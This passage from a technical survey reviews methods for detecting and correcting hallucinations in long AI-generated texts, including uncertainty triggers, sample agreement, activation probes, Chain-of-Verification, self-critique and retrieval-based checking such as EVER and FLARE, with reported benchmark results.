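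The share of hallucinated sentences among the first five fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. The drop reflects the combined effect of the trigger, the search and the repair, and the trigger was the weakest of the three. When the lowest probability among concept tokens was used to pick out false sentences, precision averaged over all thresholds was 0.62. Using the lowest probability among all tokens gave 0.57. Picking sentences at random would give about 0.47, the share that were false.

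The search-based check was much more sensitive. With every concept checked, it caught 86% of the false sentences but also rejected 48% of the correct ones. The repair step fixed 58% of the caught errors and introduced an error into 3% of the wrongly rejected sentences. If sentences were independent, these rates would leave about 25% of them false, but the measured figure was 14.5%. The extra improvement may have come from later sentences having fewer errors to build on, as Varshney and colleagues favour. However, they also graded the sentences themselves, which could have affected the result.

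Later tests of token probabilities were less encouraging. Spataru and colleagues examined 4,516 sentences by Llama 2 70B and found little correlation between a sentence's accuracy and its average entropy, variance of entropy or likelihood. Averaging each measure over five samples of the sentence did not help.

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested more ways of averaging token certainty to tell true claims from false ones, and none reliably beat guessing. They had Llama 3 8B answer 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers, then split the answers into claims and labelled each claim with the help of Google searches. Using 223 true and 223 false claims, they tested averages over all tokens, over the one, three or five least certain tokens, and over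 the least certain 5%, 10% or 15%. They repeated the tests using only tokens that belonged to names and other entities.

Their explanation is that token probabilities measure confidence in a wording rather than in a fact. A model that has learned where a bridge stands may still split its probability among "in Sydney", "in New South Wales" and "in Australia", so the first token after "in" looks uncertain even though all three answers are correct.

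Obeso and colleagues obtained better results on LongFact with a very similar model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each entity by its least certain token and reached an AUROC of 76%, where guessing scores 50%. Their labels may partly explain the difference. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as fabricated if a search found too little information about it, while Qin and colleagues counted only claims that the search results contradicted. Obscure names are hard to find online and also tend to have low token probabilities, so this signal performs better with the broader label.

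Even the better result makes a poor trigger. A threshold that flagged 10% of the correct entities caught only 36% of the fabricated ones. Triggers of this kind, including the perplexity trigger in Once-More, need little enough compute to use everywhere but will miss most factual errors in long texts.

### Agreement between samples

A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well each time it answers the same request, while invented details tend to vary. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul, Liusie and Gales in 2023, uses this difference by drawing several new responses to the original prompt and measuring how well each sentence of the first response agrees with them. It needs no outside evidence or access to token probabilities.

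One version uses BERTScore, a measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each sentence S, it finds the most similar sentence Sᵢ in each new response and computes

score(S) = 1 − average of BERTScore(S, Sᵢ)

A high score means the other responses contain nothing similar. This was the best measure in the tests by Spataru and colleagues. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.41, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in accuracy unexplained. It used three samples, and using more than five brought only marginal gains.

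Qin and colleagues tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that counts how many of 20 extra responses support a claim. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims caught. Guessing scores 50%. SelfCheckGPT scored 69.1% on LongFact, while asking the model once whether the claim was true or false scored 69.9% using a small fraction of the computation.

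Semantic entropy is a related method that measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. The system samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. If p(C) is the share of answers in cluster C, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where the sum runs over the clusters. Suppose a model answers ten times in which country Fullers Bridge stands, and seven answers amount to Australia, two to New Zealand and one to England. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80. If all ten answers mean Australia, it is zero, even if no two use the same words. Ten answers naming ten different countries would give 2.30, the maximum.

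To apply semantic entropy to a long text, a system turns each claim into a question, samples answers to it and computes the entropy of those answers. SHARS uses this measure to find passages to reject and redraw.

The largest recent comparison favours a simpler approach. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on biographies and on texts about science and geography, with ten extra responses generated for each prompt. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models for the best scoring formula in each family. The last column uses the paper's formulas to estimate the computation needed to check a response of five sentences and 25 claims.

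| What the method compares | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim with whole responses | 72–79% | 67–72% | 11 |
| Claims and responses linked in a graph | 73–80% | 66–72% | 31 |
| Answers to a question about each claim | 62–65% | 56–59% | 176 |
| Each sentence with whole responses | 65–72% | 57–67% | 10 |
| Each sentence with its closest match | 62–70% | 57–67% | 10 |
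| Answers to questions about each sentence | 65–69% | 55–63% | 65 |

The method in the first row uses a small model to estimate the probability that each extra response implies the claim, then averages the results. If the probability is 0.9 for four responses and 0.1 for a fifth, the claim scores 0.74. This method was the best or within one percentage point of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Five extra responses were usually enough.

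Semantic entropy is one of the question-based methods, which performed worst on single claims despite using the most computation. Bouchard and colleagues attribute part of this poor performance to the questions. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" naturally leads to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so correct answers can differ. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this by including the answer in the question. Earlier work on semantic entropy had better results with larger units that combined several facts.

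For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, discarding the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. A trigger with the same threshold would send half of all claims to the checker, including about 82% of the false claims and 37% of the true ones. Sending a random half would catch only about 50% of the false claims, so the trigger is far more selective than chance, but it would still leave a lot to check.

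The study graded finished responses, but the method in the first row also suits chunked generation. A system could generate the extra responses once at the start and compare every new chunk with them. The main risk is that a true detail looks doubtful because the other responses don't mention it. This may happen more often late in a text, after the best-known facts have been covered.

### Internal activations

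As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier that reads this list and estimates a property of the text, such as whether it is false. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are the learned weights and offset, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The model already computes h, so the probe can score every token with little extra computation.

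The difficult part of training a probe is getting the labels. Obeso and colleagues had five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, write long answers on general topics, famous people, scientific citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported or fabricated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Errors of this size limit how well a probe can learn and how precisely researchers can measure its performance.

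A whole entity can get a "fabricated" label even when only one of its tokens is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the last two digits. The training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the most suspicious token in each entity.

The next table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact. The "LoRA probe" is a linear probe combined with small trainable additions to the model's weights. The last column is a calculation rather than a result from the paper. It treats each entity as a chunk and assumes a starting fabrication rate of 30%. Only flagged chunks go to the checker from the earlier examples, which catches 70% of bad chunks and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The calculation also assumes that the trigger and the checker miss different errors.

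| Trigger | AUROC | Fabrications caught when 10% of correct entities are flagged | Fabrication rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 30% | 25.5% |
| Entropy | 71% | 30% | 25.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 71% | 39% | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 87% | 65% | 19.2% |
| LoRA probe | 90% | 72% | 17.6% |
| None: check every chunk | – | – | 12.5% |

With the LoRA probe, the system would check about 29% of chunks and get roughly 70% of the benefit of checking them all. With perplexity, it would check 16% of chunks and get about a quarter of the benefit.

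The probes also worked on text unlike their training data. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the LoRA probe again had an AUROC of about 90%, while perplexity dropped to 64%. On competition mathematics, which has few entities to fabricate, the LoRA probe reached 87%. The length of the training texts mattered more than their subject, as probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 10 percentage points lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts.

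A probe trained on one model could also judge another model's text, usually scoring only 2 to 4 points lower. Probes on larger models did better, and text by larger models was harder to judge. A system could therefore use a larger model to monitor a small one, or monitor a commercial model whose hidden states are not public. But the monitoring model has to process the whole text, so the extra compute is no longer negligible.

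Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable to use alone in production. They tried making the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold, but reducing fabrication meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. False alarms matter less when the probe only decides what to check, because each one leads only to an unnecessary check. The probes also focus on entities, so they can miss a sentence that falsely connects two real people.

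*DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds probes into the generation process. Its method, Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, attaches a small neural network to each layer of the model and averages the networks' outputs. Creating the training labels doesn't require web searches. The model answers questions with known answers, and for each wrong response the researchers mark the start of the error at the position where the correct answer would have been the most probable continuation. In "Fullers Bridge is located in New Zealand", that position would probably be the token "New", where the model could have written "Australia".

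The method relies on errors being easier to detect after the model has made them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a probe that read only the question predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 65%, while one that also read the answer reached 87%. The system therefore checks the last ten tokens. If the estimated probability of an error exceeds 50% at any of them, it goes back ten tokens, drafts several continuations and picks a probable one that the probe rates as low-risk.

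Factual precision on biographies rose only slightly, from 32.6% to 33.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 35.9% to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 25.6% to 28.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Redrafting cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. The probes added about 5% to the writing time, and ten rollbacks brought this to about 20%. Replacing the probes with a trigger based on the two most likely tokens lowered precision to 31.2%, 36.4% and 25.1%, which was worse than not checking at all for two of the three models, so the choice of trigger matters.

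### A running estimate for long reasoning

Judging each chunk separately can fail when the chunks form an argument. Suppose a problem gives a train's speed as 60 km/h, but the model writes 80 and then calculates that the train covers 240 km in three hours. The multiplication is correct, so a detector that looks for new errors should pass the calculation, even though the result is false and so is anything the model builds on it.

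Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate two probabilities after every sentence. The step score is the probability that the sentence introduces an error. The running score is the probability that the reasoning as a whole now rests on an error. Probes produce both scores, and the running score also takes the step score as an input. Training penalises a running score that is lower than the step score, so that a new error raises the running score quickly. The last sentence gets extra weight because the final answer depends on the state of the reasoning at that point.

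The researchers trained the probes on more than 10,000 reasoning traces from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 steps. The step score had an AUROC of 87% to 93%, depending on the model, and the running score had one of about 88%.

Judging the complete trace was harder for two of the models. The running score at the last sentence had an AUROC of 73% for Llama 3.1 8B, 81% for Qwen2.5 7B and 92% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It classified 78% of the Llama traces correctly, but 73% of that model's traces in the dataset ended in a false answer, so always predicting failure would have done almost as well.

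The running score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps. This may partly reflect the training penalty, which applies only when the running score is too low. Early errors were the hardest to catch. At a fixed threshold, the step probe flagged about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace and over 80% of those in the last. Stopping an early error before the model builds on it therefore requires a lower threshold near the start, which causes more false alarms there.

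Lu and colleagues did not test repairs. A checking loop could use the step score to select which sentence to check, and the running score to determine whether to go back further.

### Confident errors

Token probabilities and agreement between samples can reveal when a model is guessing, but not when it has firmly learned something false. If a model has learned that Fullers Bridge is in New Zealand, it writes "New Zealand" with high probability every time. Ten samples would all agree, and their semantic entropy would be zero, just as it would be for the right answer. A misleading document in the prompt can have the same effect, because every sample draws on it.

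Such errors are common enough to matter, and Tan and colleagues found them about as often in larger models as in smaller ones. Triggers based on doubt may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Asking the model to state its confidence does not solve the problem. When Qin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B state the probability that each claim was true, its balanced accuracy on LongFact was only 53.4%. They attribute this to the model giving high probabilities to false claims.

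Probes have a better chance of catching confident errors because their labels come from outside the model. If these errors leave some other trace in the hidden states, a probe can learn it. Training on external labels helped in the same tests, where a probe scored 74.4% and a version of the model fine-tuned to judge claims scored 76.1%, compared with 69.1% for SelfCheckGPT. But these results do not separate confident errors from guesses, and a firmly held false belief may look the same inside the model as a true one.

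A trigger that fires only when the writing model's confidence is low can miss confident fabrications, so it needs other checks too. The operator can always check certain kinds of content, such as dates, citations and medical doses, or check a random sample of the chunks that the trigger has passed. If a checker with its own evidence finds that 5 of 100 sampled chunks are false, the operator knows roughly how many fabrications the trigger is missing and can lower the amount of uncertainty needed to trigger a check.

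## Having the model question and criticise its own text

Once a trigger has selected a chunk, the easiest checker to set up is the model that wrote it. This self-check uses no outside evidence, so it can only help if it draws on information that was available to the model but not reflected in the chunk.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own snowballed claims when asked about them in a new session. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found a similar result with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. When they asked it for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, only about 17% of the names it gave were correct. When they asked about each name separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

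A model that is halfway through a list of politicians born in New York is likely to predict another famous New York politician, whether or not that person was born there. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" removes this bias because it asks for one fact about a named person, with no list to continue.

Training seems to contribute to the gap too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models consistently learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, and that further training damages verification less than production. It also finds that a model that has learned an updated fact may still accept the old answer as well as the new one, so a model checking its own text could confirm that a company's former director still runs it.

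### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues turned the gap into a procedure called Chain-of-Verification, in which one model does all the work:

1. It drafts a response.
2. It plans questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

Suppose the model drafts this sentence for a biography: "Michael Bloomberg was born in New York City in 1942 and served three terms as the city's mayor." It plans three questions: where Bloomberg was born, in what year, and how many terms he served as mayor of New York. It answers them in new prompts that do not contain the sentence, and gets Boston, 1942 and three. It compares each claim with the matching answer and marks the birthplace as inconsistent. Replacing only the birthplace would create a new error, because "the city's mayor" would then refer to Boston. The model therefore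 rewrites the whole sentence: "Michael Bloomberg was born in Boston in 1942 and served three terms as mayor of New York City."

The researchers tested several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in view, so it may well repeat the draft's "New York City". The two-step version answers all the questions in a separate prompt without the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, but gives each question its own prompt so that the answers cannot influence each other. The most elaborate version, factor+revise, adds the explicit comparison of claims and answers used in the Bloomberg example.

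The next table gives the results for biographies by Llama 65B. The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the score by the average number of facts.

| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

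The full procedure removed about half of the unsupported facts, but it also removed an average of about half a supported fact per biography. Hiding the draft raised the score by 2.9 points, and explicitly comparing the answers with the draft added another 7.7. A model can apparently answer a question correctly and still fail to detect that the answer contradicts its draft.

Hiding the draft mattered more on harder lists, such as orchids found only in Vietnam. There, the share of correct names rose from 12% to 15% with the joint version and to 22% with the factored one. On the lists of people by profession and birthplace, the joint version achieved most of the gain, raising the share from 17% to 29%, compared with 32% for the factored version and 36% for the two-step one.

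These gains came with a loss of correct answers. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. More than a third of the right names were lost, which the paper calls relatively small. If the revision only deleted names, the check caught 77% of the wrong ones (s = 0.77) and wrongly rejected 36% of the right ones (f = 0.36).

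The form of the question can also affect the answer. When asked for the birth date of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957. When asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes. On the harder lists, the factored version scored 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions, a small difference for a test of 55 requests. However, two different answers to an open question can both be correct, as with Katherine Ryan's several professions. The comparison step reduces this problem by letting the model mark a claim as partially consistent and keep the part that agrees.

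Dhuliawala and colleagues ran their procedure on complete drafts, but they planned the questions for biographies sentence by sentence because the prompts would otherwise have been too long. The same steps can therefore run on each chunk before the model writes the next. EVER, a method that verifies sentences during generation, has a variant that answers its questions from the model's own memory.

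### Open critique and periodic review

In an open critique, the model rereads its draft in context and writes out the problems it finds. Unlike a verification question, which directs the model to one claim, an open critique leaves the model to find the doubtful claims itself.

*Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), uses such critiques in a loop. The model writes a draft, gives feedback that names specific phrases and proposes specific changes, and then writes a new draft. It repeats this for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and feedback kept in the prompt so that it can avoid repeating its mistakes.

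The gains were large on tasks judged by style or by how well the text met stated requirements. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the score for fitting up to 30 required concepts into a text rose from 15% to 45%. Accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong.

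Some of the improvement on stated requirements came from a weak first prompt, which left out information that the feedback prompt included. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the test with the required concepts. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

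Periodic self-critique applies the same idea to a long text. Every few paragraphs, the system has the model reread what it has written alongside the request and the outline. The model lists problems and fixes them before it continues.

Such a review can catch errors that are visible in the text itself. If the second paragraph says that a company was founded in 1990 and the ninth says that it celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2005, the model can detect the contradiction without an outside source. It can also find repeated points and departures from the outline. But if the company was founded in 1987 and the model has learned the date as 1990, every paragraph may give 1990, and the review will then miss the error.

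The review also has to include the early text, since the facts that long stories later contradict mostly appear in the first third. But rereading everything means a longer input, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites evidence that models give too little weight to the middle of long inputs and that 18 models performed worse as their inputs grew. A running list of names, dates and decisions would give the model less to read, although an error in the list would spread to every later review.

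The evidence for periodic review is mostly indirect, because the *Self-Refine* tests used short, complete outputs. A model reviewing its own text can overlook even a missing list item. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models write texts containing about 30 required concepts and then check for omissions. The models' own estimates of how many texts were complete rose much faster than the true number. A program that searches for the words would not make this mistake, so a system should use one for such checks where it can.

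### When a second look makes answers worse

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on questions with known answers. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds, with no outside feedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (accuracy in %):

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
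|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions from each set, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 problems, but accuracy fell for every model. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

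Earlier studies had reported gains because they stopped the model's revisions as soon as its answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The questions have five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, for up to two rounds, would have raised the score to about 88%.

The wording of the review prompt affects how much accuracy the model loses. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to report any serious problems lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, while asking it to verify the answer and explain lowered it only to 91.0%. With the second wording, Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds. No wording raised accuracy. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) is designed to avoid biasing the model either way, with instructions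 not to assume that the answer is right or wrong and to flag an error only if the critic can identify a specific mistake.

### Why models miss their own errors

A failed self-correction can mean that the model did not find the error or that it could not fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied these problems separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" from the list it was sorting. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but the best model, GPT-4, found the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases.

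The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of each mistake. The model discarded the faulty step, generated a different one and continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step fixed 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped more than a second try alone. The repairs also made up to 11% of the originally correct answers wrong.

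Models more often found fault with flawless solutions when they judged every step separately, and especially when they reasoned about each step first. Checking a text chunk by chunk carries the same risk. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good chunks, a flawless text of 20 chunks has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm.

Later work supports this. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate errors in mathematics even when given a correct solution. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that in small models, beyond some length, longer attempts at self-correction are associated with lower accuracy.

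Models also overrate their own writing. Xu and colleagues had models translate sentences from Yoruba into English and revise the translations ten times, keeping a revision only if the model itself scored it higher. A graduate student also scored 50 examples from the start and the end for each model. Scores ran from −25 to 0, and bias was the model's score minus the student's. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, and Gemini's rose from 9.62 to 17.6. The translations became more fluent, but the student found no measurable improvement in quality.

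One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first draft said that four rats without diabetes "have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human scored it −11. After two revisions, the sentence still called the rats "non-diabetic" and still said they had developed the disease. GPT-4 now gave it a perfect score of 0, while the human still gave it −11.

The rule for keeping revisions would produce part of this rise even if the model did not favour its own text. Any judge makes errors, so keeping only the versions it scores highest also selects the ones it overrates most. The paper's resampling test fits this explanation. When Llama 2 7B chose the best of 32 translations by its own scores, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single translation. A chunked system that redraws a sentence until the writing model gives it a high score has the same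 problem.

There is also evidence that models prefer text because it is their own. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more strongly.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may correct a mistake in somebody else's text and leave the identical mistake in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Everything else stayed the same. The blind spot is

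blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. The tests included errors as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

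Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B in non-thinking mode, which generated the text in the main *Once-More* tests, went from 11.7% to 86.8% of answers correct. But every answer in these datasets contained an error, so the figures do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, the main harm in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

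Reasoning models, which learn to reflect within their reasoning traces, had little or no blind spot. The weakness also varies between tests of ordinary models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of open models corrected them robustly, including some not trained for long reasoning.

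Tsui's average describes planted errors that the models were able to correct. When the models' own errors were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a chunk into a new context therefore helps a model catch some of its errors, but in these tests most went uncorrected. Detection rates were much higher for snowballed claims, which were unusually easy to refute.

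### Critique of text about images

Self-critique can fail even when a model is describing a picture, where checking should be easier because the model can still see the picture. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model, to caption photographs and criticise its captions while looking at both the photograph and the text. The hallucination score, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the picture, rose from 0.070 to 0.080, barely more than the variation between runs (0.008). The captions' similarity to human-written ones fell from 0.588 to 0.528, which is clearer evidence that they got worse overall.

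The researchers suspected that false claims in the caption influenced how the model read the photograph. Their method, TIGER, has the model list the facts in the photograph and the facts in the caption separately. This alone brought the hallucination score back to 0.070. TIGER then uses a fixed formula to rate how poorly the photograph supports each claim, and has the model repair only the riskiest ones. Adding this step lowered the score to 0.050.

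TIGER also reduced the score by 38% to 67% on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those figures compare the full method with unrepaired captions, so they do not show whether an ordinary critique would make these newer models' captions worse.

### Separate contexts, narrower questions and training

*Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing the text in a new session, where the first draft no longer anchors the model's judgement and nothing indicates that the same model wrote it. Chain-of-Verification goes further by hiding the text while the model answers questions about it. Neither method changes what the model knows. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, because their remaining errors are deeper. If so, self-checks may become less useful as models improve,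 although Xu and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 judged their own text with less bias.

Narrower questions help only if the original request was broader than the fact in doubt. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested Chain-of-Verification without tools on four models. For formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements), the error rate was 29.5% with the procedure and 31.3% without it, which the paper counts as no improvement. This is probably because the original question was already about a single number, so a verification question could do little more than repeat it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises a similar concern about engineering, where the model may lack detailed or recent information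 and confirm a wrong answer.

Training can make a model better at finding errors and more willing to correct them. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of their five tasks, each time testing it on the fifth. It beat the much larger prompted version on four of the five tasks, with 22.3% accuracy against 11.7% on word sorting, for example. Its best accuracy was 37.7%, but in their simulations, repairs began to fix more answers than they spoiled in most tasks only when accuracy reached 60% to 70%.

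Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, apparently because it had learned a general habit of reviewing its work. That habit helps a model use knowledge it already has, but a model that never learned a compound's formation energy still needs an outside source for it.

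## Checking each chunk against outside evidence

Retrieval sends a query to a search engine or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the checker's input as outside evidence. Even if a model has firmly but wrongly learned that Fullers Bridge is in New Zealand, a web page about the bridge can expose the error.

The page helps because its mistakes have different causes from the model's. *Grading the Graders* (2026) requires this independence for objective evidence. Under its rules, a measurement or the result of running a program qualifies, but another language model's answer does not, because both models generate errors in the same way. In practice, independence is a matter of degree, since models from different families share only some of their errors.

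### EVER: one loop with two checkers

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, ran the same checking loop with and without retrieval. EVER handles each sentence as follows:

1. The model writes the sentence.
2. It lists the concepts that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places.
3. It writes a yes-or-no question about each concept. The question must name the concept and contain no pronouns, so that it makes sense on its own.
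4. It reasons about each question and labels the claim true, false or "not enough information".
5. It corrects false claims using the evidence. If a claim lacks evidence, it rewrites the whole sentence, with feedback about the problem.
6. It checks the new sentence, and repairs it again if a false claim remains.
7. If a claim still lacks support, the system marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text or declines to answer a short question.

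In the paper's example, the model writes that the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan was born on 2 November 1998 and grew up in a family of travelling circus performers. One of the questions is "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?" If a search returned a profile with a different birth date, the model would label the date false. If none of the results mentioned the family, the model would label the circus claim "not enough information".

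The two checkers differ at step 4. In the self-check, the model answers from memory, prompted by the words "According to Wikipedia". In the other checker, it answers from Google results. The table shows FActScores for biographies of the 183 people in the test by Min and colleagues. The last two columns show scores with retrieval before writing, which puts search results into the prompt at the start.

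| Writer | Unchecked | Self-check | Check with evidence | Retrieval before writing, no check | Retrieval before writing and check with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8% | 46.7% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 95.8% |

The self-check raised Llama 2 7B's score by about 10 points and the check with evidence raised it by 40. For GPT-3.5, the gains were 3 and 23 points. The passages both expose errors and supply the correct facts for the repair, and the test does not separate these effects.

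Giving the model search results before it wrote worked about as well as checking its sentences against evidence, so most of the improvement came from access to the evidence. Checking still helped when the model already had search results, reducing the share of unsupported facts from 20.6% to 13.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 7.3% to 4.2% for GPT-3.5.

The scores probably make the retrieval versions look better than they are. FActScore checks facts against Wikipedia, and a Google search for someone with a Wikipedia page will often return that page, so the checker and the grader may be using the same source. The comparison also reports only the share of supported facts, so it is unclear how many true facts the rewriting removed.

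Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The share of exact answers rose from 32.6% to 34.7% with the self-check and to 42.3% with evidence. Repeated repairs added little. GPT-3.5's biographies scored 94.5% after one round and between 93.8% and 95.2% after two to four rounds.

### Claims that the evidence does not settle

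The label "not enough information" often means that the search failed to find relevant evidence. Annotators examined 300 claims with this label and found that the evidence did not address the claim in 65% of cases. For example, one question was whether a footballer's achievements in the Mexican league had earned him a place in the national team. The search result named the tournament where he first played for Mexico, but did not explain why the team had picked him.

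In another 15% of cases, the evidence was relevant but required further inference. A further 9% of the claims were subjective, such as whether a player had "left a lasting impact on the football world". In the remaining 11%, the label was wrong because the evidence did support or contradict the claim.

A search can come up empty for both an invented award and a real but obscure one, so the system needs a rule for claims it can neither confirm nor refute. Suppose a draft makes 100 claims, of which 30 are false. The search confirms 80% of the true claims but refutes only half of the false ones, since few pages deny that someone won an award that never existed. If the system removes only the refuted claims, 15 of the remaining 85 are false, or 17.6%. If it also removes the unresolved claims, no false ones remain, but 14 true ones are lost. EVER keeps unresolved claims and labels them "not sure",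 so readers can decide whether to trust them.

### Searching when the next sentence looks uncertain

EVER checks every sentence it writes. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a more selective method. The model, a version of GPT-3.5, drafts the next sentence without documents. If every token has a probability of at least a threshold θ, the sentence stays. Otherwise the system uses the draft to search for evidence, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its prompt. At θ = 0 the system never searches, and at θ = 1 it searches for every sentence.

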